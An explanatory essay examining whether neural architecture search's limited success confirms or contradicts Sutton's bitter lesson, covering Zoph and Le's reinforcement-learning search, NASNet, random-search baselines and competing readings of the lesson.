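# Whether the limited success of architecture search confirms or contradicts the bitter lesson

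## Architecture search, the bitter lesson and the apparent conflict between them

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets from data. The network's architecture is the plan that stays fixed while the weights change, and engineers have designed it by hand for most networks. Neural architecture search automates this work with a procedure that proposes architectures, tests them and keeps the best. White, Safari and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architecture Search*, date the earliest attempts to the late 1980s and report more than 1,000 papers from the two years before their survey.

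In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of artificial intelligence research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the problem, by a large margin. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation becomes available. He called this lesson bitter because general methods beat the approach that researchers preferred.

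The record of architecture search seems to conflict with that claim. Researchers used a great deal of computation to do a job that experts had done by judgment, but the models that came to dominate AI use an architecture that people designed. How we interpret this episode also matters for the newer expectation that automated AI research will succeed by running very large numbers of experiments.

### Architectures and the two loops

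A neural network's architecture is the fixed plan of its operations, their sizes and how they connect. In a network that classifies images, for example, a typical operation is the convolution, which slides a small grid of weights (a filter) across the picture and records how strongly each patch matches it. The architecture specifies the height and width of the filters, how many each layer has, and which layers pass their output to which others, but not the values of the weights. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore behave quite differently if only one has been trained, or if they were trained on different data.

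Architecture search therefore involves two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop is ordinary training: it takes one architecture and adjusts the weights until the network makes few errors on the training examples. The outer loop chooses an architecture, waits for the inner loop to finish, checks how good the trained network is, and chooses again. White and colleagues write the two together as a single nested problem:

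$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; L_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_{w} L_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

Here $a$ is an architecture, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of candidates and $w$ is the weights. The right-hand side is the inner loop, which finds the weights $w^*(a)$ with the lowest error on the training data. The left-hand side is the outer loop, which looks for the architecture whose trained network has the lowest error on validation data, which is not used in training. The separate data matter because a large enough network can memorize its training examples, so a low training error would be little evidence that one architecture is better than another.

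Architecture search takes a lot of compute because it nests training inside an outer loop that searches over architectures. In the simplest version, each evaluation in the outer loop requires a full training run. The outer loop also has less information to guide it. During training, calculus gives the direction in which each weight should move to reduce the error. Most architectural choices provide no such direction because they are discrete. A network cannot have 7.3 layers, for example, and the usual way to find out whether an eighth layer helps is to build the network and train it.

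### The three parts of a search

In *Neural Architecture Search*, Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2019) classify methods by their search space, search strategy and way of estimating performance. Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues (2026) still use this classification to introduce the subject in *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations*.

The search space is the set of architectures that a search can propose. According to White and colleagues, common spaces range from a few thousand architectures to more than 10^20. A large space is not necessarily varied, because its networks may all resemble one another, and the search cannot find a network outside it. People define the space, and Elsken and colleagues describe a trade-off in how they do so. Prior knowledge about what good architectures look like makes the space smaller and the search easier, but it also introduces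 a human bias that may exclude new kinds of building block.

The search strategy is the rule for deciding which candidate to test next. The simplest is random search, which ignores earlier results and serves as the baseline for measuring what a more complex strategy adds. Evolutionary strategies keep a population of tested architectures, copy a good one with a small random change, and test the copy. In reinforcement learning, a program makes a series of choices that define an architecture, receives a score, and shifts its future choices toward those that scored well. Because a choice between separate operations has no gradient, some later methods blend several candidate operations in adjustable proportions, train the proportions along with the weights, and then keep the operation with the largest share.

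The third part, evaluation, gives each candidate its score. Full training is the most accurate test but takes the most computation, so researchers often use a proxy, such as a shorter training run or a smaller version of the network. Li and Talwalkar (2018), in *What is neural architecture search?*, estimated that partial training typically takes about a tenth as much computation as full training. Shortcuts such as letting many candidates share one set of weights reduce computation by a factor of a hundred to a thousand. A proxy helps only to the extent that it ranks candidates in roughly the same order as full training. White and colleagues point out that sharing weights starts to blur the three-part scheme, because choosing a candidate and scoring it become parts of one process.

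### Zoph and Le's search of 2016

Architecture search gained wide attention through *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), a paper from Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. Zoph and Le observed that a string of symbols can describe a network, so a second network can learn to generate such strings. This second network, which they called the controller, was a small recurrent network with two layers of 35 units each. A recurrent network handles a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. Zoph and Le's main task was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

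Each cycle of the search began with the controller generating a description of a network, one choice at a time. For every layer, it chose a filter height of 1, 3, 5 or 7, a width from the same four values, a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64, and which earlier layers would feed into that layer. The controller computed probabilities for each choice, sampled from them, and used the result as input to the next choice. Before counting the connections, these options allow 64 settings per layer, and so about 10^27 different networks of 15 layers.

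Software then built the network from the description and trained it for 50 epochs, or passes through 45,000 training images. Another 5,000 images were used for validation. The reward was the cube of the network's best validation accuracy over the last five epochs. Cubing widens the gaps between good networks, so accuracies of 90 and 95 percent become rewards of about 0.73 and 0.86.

The reward then changed the controller's own weights, through a standard reinforcement-learning rule known as REINFORCE. For a batch of $m$ networks, each described by $T$ choices, the controller's weights $\theta$ move in the direction

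$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_{\theta} \log P(a_t \mid a_{t-1}, \ldots, a_1; \theta)\,(R_k - b)$$

where $a_t$ is the choice at step $t$, $R_k$ is the reward of network $k$, and $b$ is a running average of earlier results. If a network beats the average, every choice in its description becomes more likely in future; if it falls short, every choice becomes less likely. The rule has no way to tell which of the choices deserved the credit. That emerges only over many samples, as the useful choices keep turning up in good networks and the useless ones turn up in good and bad alike, and it is one reason why the method needed so many.

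Zoph and Le ran 100 copies of the controller, each training eight networks at a time, so 800 networks trained at once on 800 GPUs. Candidates began at six layers and grew by two layers every 1,600 samples. The search trained 12,800 networks for a total of 640,000 epochs to choose one design. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) later reported that the search took 28 days. A footnote in that paper gives the total as 22,400 GPU-hours, but 800 GPUs running for 28 days is 22,400 GPU-days, or about 61 years on a single GPU.

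With these resources, the search roughly matched the best human designs. The simplest version found a 15-layer network with a test error of 5.50 percent. When Zoph and Le let the controller also choose strides (how far a filter moves at each step), the larger search space led to a slightly worse network, at 6.01 percent. They then added two pooling layers, which shrink the image, at positions they chose themselves, and had the controller predict 13 layers that each represented a block of three. The resulting 39-layer network reached 4.47 percent.

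Zoph and Le reached the headline error of 3.65 percent after one more change: they added 40 filters to every layer of that network, increasing it from 7.1 million weights to 37.4 million. DenseNet, a human-designed network with similar connections, had an error of 3.74 percent, and a newer variant had reached 3.46 percent. The search therefore produced a good design, which people then enlarged to make it competitive.

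In a second experiment, on a small collection of English text called the Penn Treebank, the controller designed a recurrent cell, the unit that a recurrent network applies again at every word. Zoph and Le put the number of possible cells at about 6 × 10^16 and let the controller test 15,000. The best one achieved a perplexity of 62.4, against a previous record of 66.0; perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, and lower is better. This was a clearer win than the one on images. Zoph and Le also ran a random-search baseline here, and the controller beat it on both its best cell and the average of its top cells. The first few steps of the winning cell had much in common with those of the LSTM, the human-designed cell in general use at the time.

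### From image records to the transformer

For about three years after this, architecture search did very well on images. Zoph and colleagues searched for a small block of layers on CIFAR-10 and stacked copies of it into a network for ImageNet, a benchmark of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network classified 82.7 percent correctly, 1.2 percentage points above the best published human design. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, raised the record to 83.9 percent with an evolutionary search and noted that the best image classifiers of the day came from architecture search. Builders of large language models instead adopted the transformer, which researchers designed by hand in 2017 around self-attention, an operation that lets each word in a text draw information directly from the others. So, Le and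 Liang (2019), in *The Evolved Transformer*, applied search to this architecture, but they seeded the search with the hand-designed version. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, describe self-attention as the computational foundation of modern language models. They also show that designers have continued to modify it. Of the 27 releases from 2026 that they could classify, 17 combine different kinds of attention, or attention with other mechanisms, mostly in a layer pattern that the designers set in advance. Woehrle and colleagues concede that architecture search did not find self-attention before people did, which they attribute to search spaces too narrow to contain it.

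### Three claims that seem incompatible

The conflict between this history and the bitter lesson comes down to three claims:

1. General methods that exploit growing computation end up beating methods built on human knowledge of the problem.
2. Architecture search is a general method that exploits computation.
3. Architecture search lost to hand-designed networks that people trained at scale.

Each claim has some support on its own. Sutton drew his general claim from several decades of results in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Zoph and Le's controller initially favored none of its options and learned which to favor from 12,800 training runs, which looks very much like computation replacing expertise. The language models of 2026 descend from an architecture that did not come from architecture search.

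The three claims seem to contradict one another, though each can be questioned. If methods that use computation work best in the end, and architecture search is such a method, then searched architectures should have pulled further ahead as hardware became cheaper. In language models they did not. A defender of the bitter lesson who accepts that architecture search lost has to deny that it was the kind of method Sutton meant. Someone who accepts the loss and thinks it was that kind of method has a counterexample to the lesson. The other option is to dispute that architecture search lost.

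## What the bitter lesson claims and what it predicts about architecture search

Sutton's essay is a little over a thousand words long and does not mention architecture search. Whether architecture search is the kind of method he had in mind depends on how we interpret a few short passages, and different interpretations lead to quite different expectations. Sutton has since expanded on the essay in interviews and talks.

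### The argument from cheaper computation

Sutton's argument starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which he generalizes to an exponential fall in the cost of computation. Over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the rest. He thinks most researchers work as if the computation available to them were constant, in which case building in knowledge of the problem would be one of the few ways to improve a system.

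Some simple arithmetic shows how long this could take. Suppose a general method needs $k$ times as much computation as a knowledge-based rival to perform equally well, the rival gains nothing from extra computation, and the computation that a fixed budget buys doubles every $d$ years. The general method then catches up after

$$t^* = d \log_2 k$$

years. If $d$ is two years, it makes up a thirtyfold disadvantage in about ten years and a thousandfold disadvantage in about twenty. Sutton gives no figures of this kind, although the wait depends heavily on them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, a reply he published in March 2019, cited computer architects who thought the doubling time for a single chip was lengthening from one year to twenty. With a doubling time of twenty years, a thousandfold disadvantage would take two centuries to make up. The scientist Michael Nielsen,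 in his notes on the essay, was more optimistic. He guessed that specialized chips and other improvements could still make computation a million times cheaper over the next few decades, and pointed out that growing budgets would add to the effect.

Cheaper computation is not in itself a reason to leave knowledge out, because a system could use both. Sutton accepts this but thinks the two conflict in practice. Time spent on one is not spent on the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a system in ways that make general methods harder to apply. He bases the lesson on four historical observations:

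1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning.

An early win for hand design would therefore not contradict Sutton, who expects built-in knowledge to help at first. His claim is about which approach is still improving when much more computation is available.

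### What the winning programs searched

Sutton's first example is chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through possible moves and replies, scored the resulting positions and chose the move with the best prospects. At its peak, it evaluated about 200 million positions per second, according to Nielsen. In Go, a program succeeded some 20 years later by combining a similar kind of search with learning. It played against itself to learn a value function, which estimates how likely a position is to lead to a win.

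The other two examples involve learning more than search. In the 1970s DARPA, the US defense research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. As Sutton tells it, some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants using hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a chain of unobserved states and take much more computation. Deep learning later relied even less on built-in knowledge and used even more computation. In computer vision, researchers had written programs that looked for edges, generalized cylinders (simple solid shapes) or SIFT features (hand-designed descriptions of small image patches). Trained neural networks replaced these programs.

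In these examples, "search" means search over the moves of a game, and "learning" corresponds to the inner loop of architecture search. Sutton gives no example in which an outer loop chose the design of the system. Architecture search also needs far more computation per candidate than game search. Deep Blue scored up to 200 million positions per second, whereas Zoph and Le's 2016 search took about 42 GPU-hours per network. Both procedures improve with more computation, but the same increase allows far fewer additional candidates when each one requires a training run.

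Sutton ends the essay by arguing more broadly that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so people should stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries and build in only "meta-methods" that can discover such things. These methods must be able to find useful approximations, and he wants the search done "by our methods, not by us." Whether this applies to architecture search depends on what he means by approximations, and his wording allows two interpretations. If he means what a system learns about the world, ordinary training already finds them and stores them in the weights. But an architecture can also approximate something about the world. A convolutional network, for example, is built on the assumption that the same pattern can appear anywhere in an image. If such assumptions count as approximations, his argument implies that people should leave the choice of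 architecture to an outer search loop too.

Sutton later described discovery as a process of generating variants, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. He sees the same process in evolution, the scientific method, planning, search and reinforcement learning. An evolutionary architecture search does this with networks, so it is a method of discovery in Sutton's sense. That doesn't imply it will beat human designers at any particular level of computation.

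Convolution makes the broader interpretation harder to maintain. People built in the symmetry that lets a convolutional network detect an ear in any corner of a picture. Sutton includes symmetries among what researchers should leave out, but he also counts convolutional networks among the winners. Brooks objected that human designers had supplied this ability, and that learning it from data would take many orders of magnitude more computation. He added that most machine learning problems still needed a person to design the network and its training, and called it "sleight of hand" to describe the result as success without human involvement. KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) extended this criticism to architecture search, on the grounds that even a search that improves on human designs works with a small set of components compared with all the operations a network could contain.

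Sutton's examples are easier to reconcile if the lesson is read as a comparison between competing systems. Nielsen notes that Deep Blue evaluated chess positions using roughly 8,000 features, many drawn from expert knowledge. One gave a rook about half the usual credit for a file when the pawn blocking it was in a position to capture, and Deep Blue's builders considered this feature critical in the second game against Kasparov. Nielsen therefore calls the machine a hybrid. He also guesses, admittedly without evidence, that with the computation available in 1997, a system that learned chess only from the rules would have lost badly to Deep Blue. Sutton can still count Deep Blue as a success for search because its rivals relied more on human understanding of chess and less on computation. By the same standard, a convolutional network counts as a success for learning because it has fewer built-in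 assumptions about images than a system based on SIFT features.

### Three readings of the lesson

The most modest reading is a historical generalization that, over 70 years, systems that depended on built-in knowledge lost to systems that depended more on computation. The computer scientist Anna Rogers calls this the "soft" reading in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026). In a September 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, Sutton similarly called the lesson an empirical observation about a particular period in history and said that it need not apply to the next 70 years.

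The historical generalization implies very little about architecture search. Searched and hand-designed networks both learn their weights from data, as the winning methods in Sutton's examples did. We would expect the network with fewer assumptions about images or language to do better in the long run, however it was designed. The long run here means decades, judging by the 20 years between the successes in chess and Go and the gradual spread of statistical methods through language processing. A hand-designed network that beat searched networks would be a counterexample only if it depended more on built-in knowledge than they did.

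The broader interpretation of Sutton's closing passage implies that computation will eventually find better versions of every part that people now design, including architectures. Architecture search tests this directly. If this is right, searched networks should first match hand-designed ones, as they did on images, and then outperform them by a growing margin as computation increases. Searches in which people fix fewer choices in advance should also overtake more restricted searches once there is enough computation to explore the larger space.

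Sutton gives no deadline for this forecast. He remarks that far more computation becomes available in little more than the length of a research project, which suggests a wait of several years, but the gap between computers' success at chess and at Go suggests 20. Zoph and Le published their search in 2016, so a ten-year deadline would mean the forecast has failed for language models, while a 20-year deadline would leave it open until about 2036.

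Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende, a researcher at DeepMind, who thinks the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge of the problem is weak or hard to express mathematically. In parts of physics, by contrast, the symmetries are known exactly, and networks that have to learn them from data do very badly. Engineers have no exact theory that tells them which network will work best, and they usually have to train the candidates to find out. If Rezende is right, computation should do well at designing architectures, which makes the delay in architecture search more surprising.

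Sutton's recent talks come close to the forecast. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which its student newspaper The Tech (2026) covered in May, he said he wanted to design a mind for an AI agent that "contains nothing specific to the world." In a Shanghai talk that July, which Hu Hanyan (2026) reported in *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton*, he said that people should look for the basic principles of intelligence and let the agent discover the details. He also wanted the agent to define its own subproblems. He admitted that he could not yet build such a system, and said that artificial general intelligence might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

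However, Sutton designed this agent's overall plan himself. He calls it OaK, for Options and Knowledge, and "architecture" here means the organization of the whole agent, not just one neural network. According to the NeurIPS abstract of *The Oak Architecture*, all its components learn continually, and the system learns a separate step size for each weight, which controls how much that weight changes at each update. This extends the lesson from a system's knowledge to its learning process. Sutton has thus automated many choices within the design, but he still specified the components and a five-step process from constructing a feature to using it in planning, rather than leaving them to an outer loop.

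He has also acknowledged that people still do much of this work. In the conversation with Patel, he said that deep learning has no good automatic way to make what a network learns in one situation carry over well to another, so researchers try different things by hand until they settle on a representation that works. A few automated techniques exist, but he said that modern deep learning uses none of them. His remark was about generalization, which involves more than architecture. Still, if he is right, the forecast had not yet come true in 2025 for one of the most important parts of network design.

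The third reading takes the lesson as advice to invest in methods whose results keep improving as computation grows. Patel suggested to Sutton that careful tuning by human researchers works but scales much worse than computation, and Sutton agreed. Nielsen also recommends using the lesson as a heuristic, because he does not think we can reliably work out from first principles which approach will work best. He points out that nobody produces operating systems by training neural networks, and that better algorithms based on human understanding have contributed far more to factoring large integers than faster hardware has.

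Someone who follows this advice has no reason to favor architecture search in particular, and would first ask what additional computation buys. A laboratory can spend it on the outer loop, by testing more architectures, or on the inner loop, by training one network at a larger size or on more data. If $P$ is the performance of the final network, and $C_{\text{search}}$ and $C_{\text{train}}$ are the amounts of computation spent in these two ways, the comparison is between

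$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial C_{\text{search}}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\partial P}{\partial C_{\text{train}}}$$

We can test Sutton's advice by comparing the improvement from a little more search with the improvement from a little more training. If testing more architectures soon stops helping while larger training runs continue to reduce the error, the advice is to fix a reasonable architecture and scale up its training, and we would expect hand-designed language models to succeed. If search keeps improving the result faster than training does, the laboratories that neglected it made the mistake Sutton warned about. The comparison has to cover a wide range of budgets, because a method can look best on a small budget and then level off. But a well-funded laboratory can make the comparison within one project, so the advice is much easier to test than the forecast.

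The advice also assumes that human research effort cannot grow as fast as computation. Patel asked whether this would still hold once AI systems do the research, since their number could grow along with the computation available to run them. With millions of artificial researchers, the detailed, specialized design that Sutton discourages might become worthwhile. Sutton was skeptical. He replied that AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo by learning from experience without human knowledge, so he saw no reason to bring in the expertise of other agents. But he then said it was more interesting to consider the ways many AI systems might help one another, and he did not insist that the bitter lesson would still apply. He left open whether an AI with more computation should use it to extend its own abilities or to create copies that learn about different things and report back.

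### Scale and the human knowledge in training data

Rogers contrasts the soft reading with a "hard" one, which she summarizes as "scale is all you need". She doubts that many researchers in language processing seriously believe it, because problems such as factual errors persist in very large models. The hard reading and the forecast about hand-designed parts lead to opposite expectations about architecture search. If scale is enough, nobody needs to search for a better architecture, and the computation should go into enlarging an adequate one. According to the forecast, an automatic search should eventually find something better than the hand-designed network. The success of large transformers fits the first expectation much better, so whether it supports "the bitter lesson" depends on whether someone means the hard reading or the forecast.

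Rogers's main objection concerns the soft reading. Sutton warns researchers against building their own knowledge into a system, but he does not say how to count the knowledge in the data it learns from. Rogers argues that this leaves a large loophole for language models, because people are the only source of good text. She thinks the comparison with games misled readers of the essay. A chess program can generate as many games as it needs, practice the positions it chooses, and get information of uniform quality. But someone has to write text before a model can learn from it, and the quality of the text depends on why they wrote it. In her view, synthetic text still depends on people, because the model that generates it also learned from them.

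Rogers argues that scaling has therefore increased the dependence on human knowledge. She points to the practice of selecting training data to improve results on chosen benchmarks. Older systems needed people to write hundreds of patterns by hand, and she sees the new practice as replacing each pattern with hundreds of examples. In the slides for her 2026 presentation, she concludes that this dependence is unavoidable wherever human knowledge is a large part of what a system has to model. Brooks similarly argued in 2019 that creating and labeling huge training sets is as much a way of building in knowledge as programming it directly.

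Sutton accepts much of this. He told Patel that language models use massive computation but also build in lots of human knowledge, and he called it an interesting question whether they are a case of the bitter lesson. He expects the supply of human data to limit them and systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson. Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and add learning from experience. Sutton replied that they could in principle, but that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that this happens because people get locked into the approach they started with.

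Sutton's view of language models is not entirely consistent, however. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way by ignoring core principles of intelligence*, he complains that current models receive their knowledge at design time instead of discovering it by learning. But in the conversation with Patel where he predicted that other systems would overtake them, he also said that general methods had "totally won" over methods built on human knowledge, and counted the surprising success of language models among the results he found gratifying. The two views are compatible if language models use a general learning method but depend on people for their training data.

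Rogers's objection weakens the claim that language models are a clear victory of computation over human knowledge, but it does not explain why architecture search lost. Searched networks also learned from human-made data. Zoph and Le trained theirs on labeled photographs and English text, and a hand-designed network trained on the same examples would have received the same knowledge. The data would explain the difference only if one side had much more of it, or if one kind of network made better use of it. A fair comparison of architectures therefore has to use the same training data.

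### Whether any result could refute the lesson

A defender of the bitter lesson could explain any outcome of architecture search, so the lesson doesn't predict which outcome to expect if it is defended this way. If searched networks had come to dominate, the defender could have cited them as evidence for the power of search and computation. Since they did not, the defender can say that the search spaces contained too much human knowledge and that architecture search was never the right kind of method.

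Jacob Sussmilch makes the general form of this objection in *Beyond the Bitter Lesson*. He thinks the lesson is falsifiable in principle, but that the phrase "leveraging computation" is so loose that people can apply it afterwards to almost any winning strategy. One of his examples is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a language model to reason step by step. This makes the model do more computation, but the instruction also contains a human idea about how to solve problems. Sussmilch argues that Sutton's distinction between building in discoveries and building in methods of discovery doesn't settle such cases, because the answer changes with the level of description. He describes attention as both a method for finding relevant context and a discovery about what works.

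The claim also has no deadline. Nielsen asks whether "ultimately" means 5, 20 or 100 years. In terms of the earlier formula, Sutton claims that the general method will catch up at some time $t^*$, but gives neither the doubling time nor the initial disadvantage. If hand-designed networks are still ahead after ten years, a defender can always reply that the disadvantage was larger than expected. The forecast about architectures is therefore testable only if its defender also commits to a date or an amount of computation.

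Elsken and colleagues warned in 2019 that prior knowledge in a search space could exclude new building blocks, and KDnuggets connected the limited set of components to the bitter lesson in November 2020. The explanation that search spaces contained too much human knowledge is therefore not simply an after-the-fact excuse, but anyone who uses it to defend the bitter lesson has to judge the lesson's successes by the same standard. Deep Blue had thousands of hand-designed features, and Sutton still counts it as a victory for search because it depended less on human understanding than its rivals did. Zoph and Le's controller also depended less on human judgment than its rivals, since it chose filter sizes and connections that engineers had previously chosen. If human choices in the search space disqualify the controller, then human choices in the evaluation of positions should also disqualify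 Deep Blue, which is Sutton's first example.

A defender can avoid this inconsistency by comparing how much each method relied on built-in knowledge and how much it gained from more computation. For architecture search, this means comparing the number of choices people made in defining the search space with the number they made in designing rival methods, and measuring how results changed as the search budget grew. It would count against all three readings if the searched networks had fewer built-in assumptions and kept improving with computation at least as fast as their rivals, but still lost with a budget large enough for the advantage to show.

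## How much human knowledge the search spaces contained

Most research on architecture search has used one family of search spaces, descended from the one that Zoph and colleagues designed in 2017. *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (Wan, Ru et al., 2022) surveyed a year of papers that proposed new search methods at three leading machine learning conferences. Almost 80 percent reported at least some of their main results in this family, and about 60 percent reported results only in this family. Whether architecture search was a general method therefore depends largely on how much people had decided in these spaces before a search began.

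### What people fixed and what the search chose

Zoph and colleagues noticed that successful hand-designed image networks, such as Inception and ResNet, repeat the same small group of layers many times. They had the controller design only this repeated group, which they called a cell, and stacked copies of it in an order they chose. A normal cell keeps the height and width of its input, and a reduction cell halves them. They named the resulting network NASNet.

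The controller built each cell from five blocks. For each block, it chose two inputs from the outputs of the two preceding cells and any earlier blocks in the same cell. It then chose an operation for each input, and whether to add the two results or place them side by side. That makes five choices per block and 50 for the two kinds of cell. White and colleagues put the number of possible architectures at 10^35.

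| Part of the design | What people fixed | What the search chose |
|---|---|---|
| Outer skeleton | The order of normal and reduction cells | Nothing |
| Size | The number of cells and filters | Nothing |
| Connections | Five blocks per cell, two inputs per block | Which earlier outputs each block uses |
| Operations | A menu of 13 | Two for each block |
| Combining results | Two options | One for each block |
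| Training procedure | All of it | Nothing |

Zoph and colleagues chose 13 operations for their search space because these were common in the literature on convolutional networks. All are convolutions, pooling operations or the identity, which passes its input on unchanged. The controller could arrange the operations in new ways, but human designers had already found that each one worked.

The training procedure also contained a lot of expertise. Zoph and colleagues developed a technique that switches off random paths through a cell more and more often during training, and found that it significantly improved the final networks. They also tried cutout, which hides a patch of each training image so that the network can't rely on a single detail. In one version of NASNet, cutout reduced the CIFAR-10 error from 3.41 to 2.65 percent without changing the architecture.

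### Evolution, reinforcement learning and random search in the same space

Real and colleagues measured how much the search strategy contributed. They ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search in the NASNet space, with a slightly different set of operations, and used the same code for all three to build, train and evaluate the networks. Their evolutionary method kept 100 networks at a time. In each cycle it drew 25 at random, added an altered copy of the most accurate of those 25, and discarded the oldest network.

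Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each on CIFAR-10. Each run trained 20,000 small networks for 25 epochs each and took about a week on 450 GPUs. Evolution improved fastest at first, but reinforcement learning reached a similar accuracy by the end, and both did better than random search. Both kept their advantage over random search after the researchers enlarged the best networks and trained them fully. The researchers acknowledged that random search might find equally good networks if it ran for a very long time.

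The search strategy therefore made some difference, but how much is less clear. Zoph and colleagues described random search as only "slightly worse" than reinforcement learning on CIFAR-10. They took the gap, which was smaller than in Zoph and Le's 2016 work, as a sign that the new search space was well constructed. But in another comparison in the paper, the best network from reinforcement learning was more than one percentage point ahead of the best from random search after 20 epochs of training, though such short training may have exaggerated the difference.

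On ImageNet, the choice between the two more complex strategies hardly mattered. Real and colleagues' evolved network classified 82.8 percent of images correctly, compared with 82.7 percent for a NASNet of about the same size. They reached their record of 83.9 percent by manually enlarging the evolved network from 87 million to 469 million weights.

### The random baselines of 2019

Many papers on architecture search compared their method with a very weak version of random search. The paper on ENAS, a reinforcement-learning method with shared weights, tested a single random architecture. The paper on DARTS, which blends candidate operations, tested 24 on images. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) gave random search about as much computation as DARTS and ran it in the same space, a simplified relative of the NASNet space.

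The random search had two versions. The first trained many random architectures for one epoch, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and repeated this up to 300 epochs. This let it test more than 700 architectures on CIFAR-10. The second trained one shared set of weights, activating a different random architecture at each step. It then used these weights to score thousands of random architectures and picked the best. In both versions, earlier results did not influence which architectures the search drew next.

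| Method | CIFAR-10 error (%) | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline reported with DARTS | 3.29 | 59.4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03 | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85 | 55.5 |
| DARTS | 2.76 | 55.7 |

Lower is better in both columns. Random search, when given enough compute, closed most of the gap to DARTS on images and roughly matched it on text. Its small lead on text is unreliable because a second run with different random seeds scored worse, at 56.5. On images, six runs of random search with shared weights averaged 2.92 percent error.

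Li and Talwalkar also had to tune their method. In preliminary tests, random search with shared weights averaged an error of 3.45 percent with the settings DARTS used, and 3.03 percent with better settings and more computation. DARTS had an error of 2.94 percent in the same tests, so these adjustments made a much larger difference than the choice of search method. On the Penn Treebank, a hand-designed recurrent network with a more elaborate output layer did better than all the searched networks, with a perplexity of 54.4, although Li and Talwalkar expected the same layer to improve their own network too.

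These results come from selecting among random candidates, so they don't measure how good a typical candidate is. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) distinguishes random search from random sampling, which draws one architecture and returns it without testing alternatives. A strong result from random sampling means that good networks are common in the search space.

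Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, applied random sampling to eight search methods and five image datasets. For each combination, they drew eight random architectures from the method's own space, ran the search eight times, and trained all 16 networks with the same procedure. They then calculated the relative improvement

$$RI = 100 \times \frac{Acc_m - Acc_r}{Acc_r}$$

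where $Acc_m$ is the average accuracy of the searched networks and $Acc_r$ that of the random ones. The improvement was negative in 13 of the 40 cases, which means the searched networks were worse than the average random one. The results ranged from a loss of 3.44 percent to a gain of 2.87 percent, and only one method, PDARTS, achieved a gain on all five datasets. On CIFAR-10, the best method gained 0.69 percentage points.

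The training procedure mattered more than the architecture. Yang and colleagues took eight random architectures from the DARTS space and trained them on CIFAR-10 with different combinations of known techniques, such as cutout, wider layers and longer training. Accuracy differed by more than three percentage points between the simplest procedure and the most elaborate. With the best procedure, one of the eight networks reached 98.15 percent, 0.25 points below the record at the time.

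Yang and colleagues trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space with the usual procedure. Their accuracy averaged 97.03 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 96.18 to 97.56 percent. Differences this small are hard to distinguish from chance. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures twice with different random seeds, the accuracy of a network changed by 0.13 points on average, and the rankings from the two runs agreed only moderately.

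### Why good random networks point to the designers of the space

We can divide the improvement of a searched network over an earlier design into two parts. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy of the earlier design, $\bar{A}$ the average accuracy of random members of the search space under the new training procedure, and $A_s$ the accuracy of the searched network. Then

$$A_s - A_0 = (\bar{A} - A_0) + (A_s - \bar{A})$$

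The first part requires no search, so the credit for it belongs to whoever designed the space and the training procedure. The search can account for only the second part. DARTS had an error of 2.76 percent, or an accuracy of 97.24 percent, which is 0.21 points above the average of the 214 random networks, though the comparison is approximate because the figures come from different papers. That gain removes about 7 percent of the random networks' errors, but it is still small next to the three points that depended on the training procedure.

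A high average does not prove that the space contains much knowledge, however, because almost any reasonable network might do well on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues tested this in part by replacing the DARTS operations with a deliberately inefficient set that included very large convolutions. The average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points, so the choice of operations contributed little. They concluded that the hand-designed structure of the cells probably explained the good results. But both sets of operations were tested within that structure, so the experiment does not show how much accuracy would fall with a worse one.

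Wan and colleagues analyzed 2,589 of the best architectures in a collection of more than 50,000 from the DARTS space. On average, they could disable six of an architecture's 16 operations before its accuracy dropped significantly. Only three of the seven kinds of operation mattered much: two sizes of separable convolution, which takes less computation than standard convolution, and the skip connection, which passes information past other operations unchanged. Replacing the reduction cell with a copy of the normal cell made no significant difference, although searching for both raises the number of architectures from about 10^9 to 10^18.

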